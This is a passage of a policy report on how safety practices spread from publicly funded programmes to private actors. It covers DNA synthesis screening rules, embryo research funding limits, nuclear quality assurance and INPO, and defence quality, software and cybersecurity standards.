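One option listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* is for Congress to limit where such research takes place, for instance by setting standards for how laboratories are designed and run. Such a law could also apply to private laboratories.

### Reaching private laboratories through their suppliers

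Most laboratories order some of their DNA online from companies that make it to a given sequence. A supplier can screen each order by comparing it with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. Screening gives the government a way to influence private laboratories without identifying them, because they often buy from the same suppliers as publicly funded ones.

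Screening synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. The government first issued guidance in 2010, and suppliers turned it into an industry standard, which they updated in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal funding. Anyone with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

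The framework did not bind suppliers directly, but some responded to it. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* notes that federally funded customers must buy from compliant companies and declares that Molecular Assemblies complies. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* explained the rule to the company's customers. These statements are good evidence that a condition on buyers can influence sellers, but because they are self-attestations, they don't reliably show how well the sellers screen.

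In the one widely reported test of suppliers, 36 of 38 filled orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed the orders in 2023 and reported the results in 2024. The test showed that voluntary screening was weak, but it took place before the framework existed, so it cannot establish whether the funding condition improved screening.

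That condition had little time to work. Funded customers were to start checking their suppliers on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292 called for a revised or new framework within 90 days. The White House issued one on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, and it will not take full effect until October 2027. The security non-profit NTI explains how the framework will work in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

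Recipients of federal life sciences money, and their subrecipients, will have to buy from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers and screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. It must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers itself, so the government will no longer rely mainly on their own assurances.

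Experts quoted in a Chinese newspaper report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), welcomed the policy with reservations. Esvelt thought the 50-nucleotide threshold left too much unscreened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to take back old machines but does not require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but questioned whether NIST would have the money to carry it out in time.

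For private laboratories, the outcome depends on what suppliers do with orders the policy does not cover. NTI notes that a supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may screen them all, but nothing requires it to. Screening everyone may be simpler than keeping two procedures, and Esvelt hopes suppliers will do so. If they do, the norm will have spread from publicly funded research to private work. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and a customer who wanted to avoid questions would look for one of them. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which would still leave some that do not.

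Gene-splicing companies in the 1970s probably followed voluntary rules partly to avoid a law. Many DNA suppliers now want one, because screening costs money and rivals that skip it can charge less. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes the commercial argument for such a law, which would shut suppliers that refused to screen out of the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds that foreign suppliers could also start screening to keep access to the American market, without a treaty.

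Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, are the main candidates for a law on DNA synthesis screening. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law covering every supplier, whether or not the buyer has federal money, and to pass it early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) suggested that Congress clarify the government's power to regulate DNA synthesis under the two statutes behind the Select Agent rules. Those statutes already apply to private laboratories, and screening could rest on the same legal basis.

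### When the government refuses to pay

By contrast, the government largely declined to fund research on human embryos, and so gave up the chance to attach conditions. From 1975, federal rules required a national ethics board to review any proposal for federal funding of research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which eggs are fertilised outside the body. The board concluded in 1979 that some of this research was ethically acceptable, but the health department let the board lapse the next year, and without it no project could qualify. Congress removed the review requirement in 1993. Since 1996 it has added the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to the department's annual budget, barring the use of that money to create embryos for research or to carry out research that destroys them.

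Under the funding ban, IVF developed without federal research money. Doctors in Norfolk, Virginia, delivered the first American IVF baby in December 1981, and patients' fees paid for much of the industry that followed. The health department's rules on research with human subjects mainly cover work that it funds or conducts, so a private clinic could try a new technique without the ethics review that a federal grant would have required.

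Some federal rules still applied to fertility clinics, however. A 1992 law requires clinics to report their success rates to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the main penalty for not reporting is that the agency names the clinic. The law also provided for a model programme that states could choose to adopt for certifying embryo laboratories. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stronger powers. Since 2005 it has required fertility clinics that handle donated eggs, sperm or embryos to register, and it requires most donors to be screened for infectious diseases.

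The FDA can also stop a technique. In the late 1990s a private programme in New Jersey injected material from donors' eggs into the eggs of infertile women, and several had babies. In 2001 the agency told researchers that they needed its permission for such procedures, and American clinics largely stopped offering them. In December 2015 Congress barred the FDA from spending money on applications to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. This restriction on public funds also blocks clinics that take no public money, because the law requires them to get the FDA's permission first.

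In 2017 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University reported using non-federal money to edit genes in human embryos. No federal law prohibited the experiment, though some states restrict embryo research. The FDA's authority does not generally extend to embryos that stay in the laboratory.

One safety norm did reach this privately funded work. In 1979 the national ethics board proposed that researchers keep embryos alive for no more than 14 days, as a condition for funding that never came. Scientific societies later recommended the same limit, and in 2016 a team at Rockefeller University in New York followed it, although no federal law required them to. The American board may not have been the only source of the norm, because Britain had made the limit law in 1990 and the team could have learned it from there.

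## How did commercial nuclear power take up government safety practice?

In the 1950s, an American electricity company that wanted a reactor needed the government's consent at almost every step, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made the material for the country's bombs, also owned all the reactor fuel. This gave the government unusual power to set conditions on access, whereas biotechnology companies could buy bacteria and glassware without asking NIH. Yet two safety practices that the industry later took from government programmes, quality assurance and strict operating discipline, were not conditions of fuel supply. A licensing rule introduced quality assurance, and people brought operating discipline with them, mostly after an accident had frightened their employers.

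### Fuel, licences and liability

Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear material in 1946. *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985) recounts how the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a private nuclear power industry. Companies could own reactors, but according to a note in the U.S. Code, the government kept title to all the special nuclear material, mainly enriched uranium and plutonium, that licensed plants used or produced. Utilities leased their fuel from the Atomic Energy Commission and needed a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it.

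President Lyndon Johnson signed a law on August 26, 1964 that let companies own their nuclear fuel. Leasing ended over the following decade, but the government kept control through licences.

While the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, it concentrated on getting reactors built. It paid about $50 million towards Shippingport, the country's first large civilian nuclear plant, and supplied the fuel, while the local utility contributed $5 million and a site. From 1955 it offered other utilities money and technical help through a programme that produced 14 plants. But its 1956 rules on permits and licences did not require a quality assurance programme, according to *History of 10CFR50, Appendix B* (CER Corporation, 1993), by the quality engineer Marc Meyer. In October 1966 the AEC reviewed ten of the smaller plants and found control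 rods that jammed and heat exchangers that had arrived from the factory with bad welds and leaking tubes. Six of the ten had closed permanently by late 1968.

The United States used its fuel exports to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. It supplied reactors and enriched uranium to countries that promised not to make bombs and accepted safeguards, the accounts and inspections that track nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, gradually took over most inspections. Safeguards did little to prevent accidents, and they worked best while buyers had no other supplier. In 1978 Congress widened the condition to cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, much as an institution-wide condition covers all of a grant recipient's laboratories. India refused, and France took over the fuel supply for the American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai.

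The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 protected companies from ruinous liability. Insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, which worried utilities and manufacturers. The act required operators of large reactors to buy that cover as a condition of their licence, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped total liability at $560 million. The cap mainly persuaded more utilities to build reactors. It gave the AEC little extra power over those that had already decided to build, since they needed a licence anyway. Critics have long argued that a cap also weakens the incentive to be careful, because victims or taxpayers bear the losses above it. A 1975 amendment partly addressed this by making reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, up to $5 million per reactor. Congress raised that limit to $63 million in 1988.

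The 1988 amendments also dealt with the companies that ran the government's nuclear sites, such as weapons plants and laboratories. The government had been covering these contractors against the cost of accidents, including accidents they caused. A penalty section added on August 20, 1988 (U.S. Code, 2010) let the Energy Department fine contractors up to $100,000 a day for each breach of its nuclear safety rules, although Congress at first exempted the non-profit operators of several national laboratories. A company that ran a weapons plant and also made valves for utilities risked these fines only for its work at the weapons plant, so the penalties are not evidence that safety practice spread beyond government work.

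### How a military quality standard became a licensing rule

Quality assurance means the planned checks and records that give grounds for confidence that a part will work. For a weld in a cooling pipe, it covers who made the weld, which drawing they followed, who inspected it and what happened if it failed. The military required its suppliers to run quality assurance programmes under a standard called MIL-Q-9858A, which applied far beyond nuclear work.

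In October 1966 an unauthorised design change caused part of the core to melt at Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit. The next month Milton Shaw, head of the AEC's reactor development division, told the American Nuclear Society that bad components were putting the whole technology at risk. Three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire in January 1967, which investigators partly blamed on poor manufacturing and quality control. The AEC's licensing boards, which held hearings on each application, began asking utilities about quality. In September 1967 they asked the AEC for written criteria for judging the answers.

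Wilbur Morrison, who got the job, had been nuclear power superintendent at the Navy's Charleston shipyard. Earlier, at an AEC field office, he had helped audit contractors against MIL-Q-9858A. He was also working on earthquake rules, and a year later the criteria still did not exist.

The AEC's lack of quality assurance criteria became embarrassing in September 1968, at a hearing on the Zion plant in Illinois. Two members of the hearing board, John Buck and Steward Forbes, questioned the utility, Commonwealth Edison, which had no quality assurance department. Buck said it disturbed him that the Navy and NASA had strict criteria and the AEC had none. He added that he had just visited another of the company's plants, where the wooden forms gave way during a concrete pour and wet concrete fell on the workmen. Forbes called the company's arrangements "essentially" a "trust me" programme. The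 hearing closed without a construction permit.

Commonwealth Edison consulted Navy and NASA specialists and within seven weeks had a new plan based on MIL-Q-9858A. Morrison and a colleague who had managed quality at a NASA research centre wrote 15 criteria for judging the plan, and CER Corporation traces 63% of the criteria's requirements to the same military standard. In December an AEC team visited the site and two contractors and found that Commonwealth Edison was properly applying 7 of the 15 criteria. The company promised to fix the rest and got its permit nine days after a second hearing.

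Of the cases in this history, this one comes closest to a private firm adopting a military practice that no rule required. It is a weak example because the people asking for the practice could refuse the permit.

AEC staff then argued over whether the criteria should be guidance or law. Harold Price, the director of regulation, chose law, and the AEC issued the criteria in June 1970 as Appendix B to its reactor licensing rules. The 18 criteria cover the work from design and purchasing to audits, and they require utilities to make their suppliers run quality programmes too. In its *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR Part 50* (1969), the AEC acknowledged that it had considered Defense Department and NASA requirements. CER Corporation traces about 29% of the final rule to the military standard, 8% to NASA's and 38% to a standard the AEC was writing for its own reactors, so roughly three-quarters of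 the rule came from publicly funded programmes. Another 8% came from the engineering profession's code for reactor vessels.

The industry had doubts about the rule, and an advisory committee of contractors felt that the AEC was ignoring its comments. As a concession, the AEC agreed to try the rule first at Surry, a plant under construction in Virginia. Nine AEC audits up to April 1970 suggested that Surry generally complied. That month the welding superintendent, Carl Houston, resigned after about two months in the job, and in July he wrote to the AEC about defective welds in safety piping. The utility hired an outside institute to re-examine 650 questionable welds, and 15% needed repair, even though the programme the auditors had reviewed was sound on paper.

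CER Corporation compared plants built before and after Appendix B and concluded that the rule had produced major improvements. But newer plants also had better designs and more experienced builders, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from the rule's. Utilities had planned to run their plants at about 70% of capacity but managed less than 60% in the 1970s, and three energy researchers quoted in the history attributed most of the shortfall to ordinary equipment such as valves. Suppliers also did not always meet the requirements passed down to them, and in the late 1980s inspectors found counterfeit or fraudulent parts at 72 of 113 operating plants.

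### The people Rickover trained

Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in the Navy and the AEC at the same time, so one office could choose the designs, supervise the manufacturers, approve the procedures and train the crews. He interviewed the officers himself. Trainees studied reactor physics, qualified on a working reactor on land and learned to follow written procedures exactly. The rest of the fleet heard about problems on any one ship. Duncan writes in an official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, that there was only one ultimate authority, and that officers and industry executives who were slow to see this could lose their jobs.

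Civilian nuclear power first took up government safety practice at Shippingport, where Rickover's organisation directed the reactor's design and kept a representative on site who could order a shutdown. After that, the practice spread as people moved to new jobs. Shaw had worked for Rickover for years before he took over reactor development at the AEC, where he imposed much the same demands on contractors. Utilities hired Navy veterans to run their plants because the Navy was the largest source of people who had already run a reactor, and it had trained them at public expense, but hiring them did not oblige a utility to run its plant as the Navy did.

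### What Three Mile Island revealed

On March 28, 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators saw the water level rising in one tank, concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

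The four operators on duty during the Three Mile Island accident were all Navy veterans, according to a photograph caption in Devanney's *TMI Lessons*. The President's Commission, chaired by John Kemeny, nonetheless found that training was deficient, procedures were unclear and organisations had failed to learn from earlier incidents. It blamed the utility, its suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, and concluded that such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

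The President's Commission found surprisingly little trace of naval practice in the control room at Three Mile Island, partly because operators who came from the Navy brought their own habits but not Rickover's organisation. In the Navy, a single office was responsible for a reactor from design to disposal. The commission described responsibility at Three Mile Island as divided within the parent company. Some utilities also relied heavily on their suppliers and the NRC, even for decisions that were legally their own.

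Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a similar valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, and caught the mistake in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged that all operators be warned, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), which reviewed eight investigations of the accident, reported that the regulator, the NRC, had known of many of the deficiencies for some time and had not considered most of them important.

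Some practices that carried over from the Navy may have done harm. Operators had learned never to let the reactor's pressurizer tank fill completely, since a full tank leaves no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. Some accounts trace their fear of this to submarine training. A submarine reactor is much smaller and gives off far less heat after it shuts down, so temporarily losing some cooling is less dangerous there. But the plant's own procedures and the manufacturer's training taught the same caution, so the Navy is not solely to blame.

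Appendix B offered little help either. It nominally covered plant operation, but CER Corporation points out that its criteria barely mention operation and omit maintenance. The AEC had based it on manufacturing standards, while the main failures at Three Mile Island were in how the plant was run.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident. It takes no public money. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. His successor, Zack Pate, had also served in nuclear submarines and worked for Rickover, and many of the early staff came from the same programme. INPO could do for the industry some of what Rickover's office had done for the fleet, such as setting operating standards and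 telling every plant about problems at any one of them.

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. Every two years or so, a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant, where they watch operators and maintenance crews at work and read the records. The team gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it has disclosed them at meetings where all the chief executives were present, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. Confidentiality is supposed to make staff franker with the inspectors, but it also keeps people who live near a plant from finding out what the inspectors think of it.

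In 1980 utilities set up a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It later began requiring INPO membership and considering INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Because the utilities owned the insurer, each had a financial interest in the others' conduct.

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of INPO, describes an extraordinary transformation in nuclear safety and calls the success of this self-regulation surprising. The title refers to a belief among utility executives that another serious accident anywhere could close everybody's plants. On this view, that belief led them to accept inspection by competitors. It helped that most utilities then had a local monopoly, so a company gave little away by teaching its methods to another.

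The industry's performance did improve, though not straight away.

| Year | Average share of maximum possible output that US reactors produced |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 56% |
| 1985 | 58% |
| 1990 | 66% |
| 2000 | 88% |

Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a better sign of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every utility joined at the start and there are no American plants without it to compare. The NRC tightened its own requirements in the same years, and from the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which let owners keep more of the profit from a plant that ran well. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mostly through shorter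 outages. High output is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, which INPO had been inspecting for two decades, discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel.

Peer pressure had already fallen short at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, which carried more weight because the plant was already closed, and the company's top executives soon left.

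Training followed a similar course. INPO began accrediting utilities' training programmes in the early 1980s, and the NRC relied on this accreditation, although Congress had told it in 1982 to set its own training requirements. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the NRC's policy was not enough. The NRC issued a binding rule in 1993, by which time every plant already had accredited training.

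### Public money, law, insurers and the accident

Public money paid for developing both practices and for training many of the people who spread them. This funding mattered, since a utility could hardly have invented Rickover's methods by itself, but the conditions attached to the money and the fuel seem to have done little to spread either practice.

The Atomic Energy Commission owned the fuel for ten years under the 1954 Act without asking for quality assurance. Congress let companies own the fuel in 1964, and the Commission issued its quality assurance criteria, Appendix B, six years later.

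Licensing law did most to spread quality assurance. Commonwealth Edison rewrote its quality assurance plan within weeks of a hearing that left it without a permit, and few examples in this field have such clear timing. The law had less effect when it came late. After Three Mile Island, the NRC wrote extra quality requirements for plants it had not yet licensed, but CER Corporation records that in 1982 or 1983 utilities cancelled all ten projects the NRC had named.

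Insurers played a smaller but early part. From the end of 1967, more than two years before Appendix B, the engineering profession's code required makers of reactor vessels to run a quality programme and to contract with an independent inspection agency, usually a large insurance company. After 1980 the utilities' own insurer reinforced INPO, though nobody can separate the insurer's effect from that of the ratings it relied on.

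The Three Mile Island accident best explains why utilities set up INPO when they did. Fermi 1 had also suffered a partial meltdown, in 1966, but utilities did not set up a similar organisation then. They had much more to lose by 1979, when about 70 reactors were running and many more were under construction. The crisis had been covered on national television, and the clean-up would cost around $1 billion. By then there were also enough people with naval training to staff INPO.

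### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to license reactors faster. Appendix B remains in force so far, and new licensing rules for advanced reactors, dated March 30, 2026, still require operators to follow it (Code of Federal Regulations, *Quality assurance*, 2026). On July 1 the NRC proposed a package of 17 changes, which POWER Magazine calls its most visible step yet under the order. One change would let companies choose a new, internationally aligned quality standard instead of Appendix B, according to the NRC's summary. Suppliers have wanted something like this for decades, because few of them sell enough nuclear parts to justify a separate quality programme. If many companies chose the new standard, Appendix B, which descends from MIL-Q-9858A, would matter less, and more suppliers might be willing to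 serve the industry.

Another change could again bring safety practice from government reactors into commercial ones. A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 lets a company support its licence application with the Energy or War Department's earlier authorisation of a demonstration reactor of the same design. The company must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). How much safety practice carries over will depend on how demanding the two departments were and how closely the NRC checks their work.

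Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to matters such as "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. In 1967 the committee had pressed the AEC about quality assurance at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The plant's reactors were to be the first above 1,000 megawatts, so they would presumably have counted as novel. A fire in 1975 closed the plant for more than a year.

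## Did defence contracts change how firms build and secure their products?

MIL-Q-9858, the military standard behind the nuclear industry's quality assurance rule, also spread to factories that had no government customers. The Pentagon has since tried to change how its suppliers write software, design secure computers and protect data. Commercial firms widely adopted its methods for quality and software development but mostly ignored its ratings for secure computers. The Pentagon's plan to have outsiders check contractors' cybersecurity stalled in July 2026.

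### From MIL-Q-9858 to ISO 9001

The Pentagon issued MIL-Q-9858 in 1959 and revised it as MIL-Q-9858A in 1963. Before that, government inspectors had mostly checked finished goods and rejected the bad ones. The new standard required contractors to run a documented quality programme, and a government representative could reject the programme itself. Contractors had to calibrate their gauges, control changes to drawings, check what their suppliers delivered and record what they did with faulty parts.

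NATO countries bought weapons from each other's factories and wanted common rules, so in 1968 the alliance issued AQAP-1, a standard closely resembling the American one. Britain's Ministry of Defence adapted it in the early 1970s and assessed its suppliers against it. Other large British buyers ran their own checks, so one engineering firm could face several separate audits. In 1979 the British Standards Institution published a civilian version, BS 5750, partly so that a single assessment could satisfy all these buyers. The International Organization for Standardization based ISO 9001, published in 1987, closely on BS 5750.

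By then the pressure on firms came mainly from customers and from governments that promoted certification. Britain subsidised consultants for small firms that wanted a certificate. From about 1990, European rules let makers of some regulated products use an approved quality system as part of their proof of safety, which gave American exporters a reason to adopt one. In 1996 the Pentagon cancelled MIL-Q-9858A and accepted ISO 9001 from its contractors instead. Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Macpherson (2002) studied how certificates spread across 85 countries and found that governments and foreign multinationals did the most to compel firms to get them. By 2021 there were more than a million valid certificates worldwide.

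Counting certificates is much easier than finding out whether products improved. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared firms that adopted ISO 9001 with firms that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, though the total cost of injuries did not. These results reflect well on the firms, but none of them measures product quality.

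Ann Terlaak and Andrew King (2006) followed American factories over 11 years and found that those with certificates grew faster, especially where buyers had trouble judging suppliers. Improvements in the factories' operations did not explain the growth. The certificate itself probably attracted customers, which helps explain why firms wanted it. The results also suggest that certification may have done little to improve how the factories operated.

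Under ISO 9001, the firm also decides what it is trying to make. Richard Buetow, Motorola's head of quality, said in the early 1990s that a company could get certified for making concrete life jackets as long as it followed its own procedures. Something close to this happened at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, had approved its quality system since 1997, yet for years the company filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

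### A rating scale for software makers

In the early 1980s, much of the Pentagon's software arrived late, over budget or full of faults. In 1984 the Pentagon founded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Air Force asked the institute for a way to tell which bidders could deliver. Watts Humphrey, formerly of IBM, led the work. The institute published a questionnaire for judging contractors in 1987 and the full Capability Maturity Model in 1991.

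The model places a software organisation on one of five levels. At level 1, success depends on the talent and stamina of individuals. A level 2 organisation tracks requirements, costs and schedules well enough to repeat an earlier success, and at level 3 all its projects follow a standard written process. Level 4 organisations measure that process and the quality of its products, and level 5 organisations use the measurements to find and remove the causes of defects.

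Military buyers used these evaluations to choose contractors, and in October 1999 the Pentagon made level 3 the expected standard for software contractors on its largest programmes. Banks and telephone companies faced no such rule, yet by about 2000 most of the organisations reporting ratings to the institute were commercial. Indian outsourcing companies were especially keen, and by the early 2000s more than half of the organisations known to have reached level 5 were in India. These companies were selling to American customers who had never seen their offices, and Terlaak and King found that a certificate helped most in that situation.

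The evidence about products is better here than for ISO 9001. In an early study, James Herbsleb and colleagues at the institute (1994) collected results from 13 organisations that had used the model. The median organisation cut defects reported after release by 39% a year and raised productivity by 35% a year. But these organisations had volunteered their data, and the institute had an obvious interest in favourable results.

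Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter (2000) had a stronger design. They counted defects in 30 software products that one large company built over 12 years, as its rating rose. Higher ratings went with fewer defects. The extra procedures took effort, but the company saved more effort by having fewer defects to fix. In 2012 Harter and Slaughter, with Chris Kemerer, analysed 7,545 defects at a major software firm and found that higher ratings also made severe defects less likely. Each study covered only one company, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

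Companies could still abuse the rating. Christopher Koch reported in *Bursting the CMM Hype* (2004) that some advertised a level earned by one part of the business as if it applied to all of it. The software tester James Bach had objected in 1994 that Microsoft, Apple and other successful companies would probably have scored level 1. The model caught on mainly among firms that wrote software to order. It was less useful to firms that competed on new features and whose customers could try the product before buying it.

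### The Orange Book

In the 1970s, teams hired to attack the military's computers broke into almost all of them. The Pentagon's Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), responded in 1983 with criteria for rating commercial computer systems. People called the document the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover.

| Rating | What a system needed |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing: this was the rating for systems that failed to reach any other |
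| C1 | Users log in and can protect their own files |
| C2 | A log of each person's actions, and removal of leftover data before anyone else uses the same storage |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret" on data, which the system enforces whatever a file's owner wants |
| B2 | A design built around a formal security model, and a search for hidden channels that could leak data |
| B3 | A security core small enough for experts to analyse and test thoroughly |
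| A1 | The same functions as B3, with mathematical proof that the design obeys the security model |

In July 1987 a federal committee told agencies that their multi-user computers holding classified or sensitive information must have C2 protection within five years. "C2 by '92" became an industry slogan. The idea was that manufacturers would build security into their ordinary products to win federal sales, so other customers would get it too.

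In 1990, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled a project to build a system rated A1 under the Orange Book. Customers had already begun testing the system, but too few wanted to buy it, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) by Steven Lipner, who led the project. The Orange Book mainly emphasised labels and proof of sound design, but few organisations outside the military sort their data into secret and top secret, and many military offices preferred to buy cheaper computers with more features.

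David Clark and David Wilson had also pointed out in 1987 that the Orange Book was written almost entirely around secrecy, while businesses worry more about someone altering a record, for instance to steal money, than about someone reading it.

Government evaluators also took years to assess each product, while products changed every year or two. Windows NT 3.5 went on sale in September 1994 and received its C2 rating in the summer of 1995, when Microsoft was already selling the next version. The rating covered only a computer with no network connection. Agencies kept buying unrated systems, with little consequence for anyone, so a manufacturer that had spent heavily on a rating could lose the sale to one that had not sought a rating.

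The Orange Book was largely, but not completely, a failure. Individual accounts, file permissions and activity logs, which its C2 rating required, are now standard in commercial operating systems. It is hard to say how much the Pentagon contributed to this, since IBM had sold software with similar functions since 1976. The harder requirement, evidence that the protections could withstand an attack, did not become normal commercial practice. Microsoft overhauled how it wrote code only after worms spread through its customers' networks in 2001. In October 2002 Windows 2000 passed an evaluation under the international criteria that had replaced the Orange Book, but Microsoft was still issuing patches for serious flaws in the system.

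### Contractors grade their own cybersecurity

The Pentagon next turned to the security of its contractors' own networks. About 200,000 companies supply it, and many hold unclassified information that the law restricts, such as technical drawings. Since 2016, companies holding such information have had to meet 110 security requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The requirements come from Special Publication 800-171 of NIST, the federal standards institute, and cover matters such as who can log in, how the firm monitors its network and what it does after a break-in.

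For years defence contractors simply promised to comply with security requirements. Since late 2020 many have also had to submit a score, which they calculate themselves. A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, so the lowest possible score is −203. A firm without multifactor authentication, which adds a second check on top of a password, loses five points.

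Government audits have repeatedly found large gaps in contractors' security. A 2019 audit found missing controls at nine contractors. Auditors had started with 26, but only nine held contracts they could use, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). In the roughly three years before the audit, contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) listed 24 recommendations from earlier audits that were still open. Failure to enforce multifactor authentication was among the most common weaknesses. Auditors don't pick contractors at random, so these findings don't show how common such gaps are across the industry.

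LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, scored its own cybersecurity at 110, the maximum, in October 2021. Government assessors scored it at −170 in 2024. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reports that the company had earned just over $682,000 from the two Navy contracts involved. In June 2026 it agreed to pay $507,144, about three-quarters of that amount, to settle a case under the False Claims Act. The settlement contains no admission, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* describes the claims as allegations only.

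In March 2025 another contractor, MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104, but a consultant it hired later calculated the score as −142. The company did not correct the score for almost a year, until after it had received a subpoena. The Justice Department has also pursued a contractor's owner. The private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners joined its company Aero Turbine in a $1.75 million settlement over controls allegedly missing between 2018 and 2020, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims With PE Firm and Government Contractors*.

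Penalties of this size would deter most small firms if they expected to be caught. But if the chance of being caught were one in 20, the expected cost of a settlement like LOGZONE's would be about $25,000, before legal fees and lost business. The true odds are unknown, but there have been dozens of cases at most so far.

### Outside audits, and why the Pentagon suspended them

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon set up in 2020, was supposed to end the reliance on self-attestation. It borrowed the idea of levels from the software model, and it added no new requirements for most firms. Its purpose was to check the ones they already had. After suppliers objected to the cost of the first version, the Pentagon cut the scheme back in 2021 to three levels:

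- Level 1 covers basic contract information. Firms assess themselves every year against 15 requirements.
- Level 2 covers the more sensitive information and all 110 requirements. Some firms could assess themselves, but those with defence-related information would need an audit by an approved private assessor every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical data, with government assessors doing the checking.

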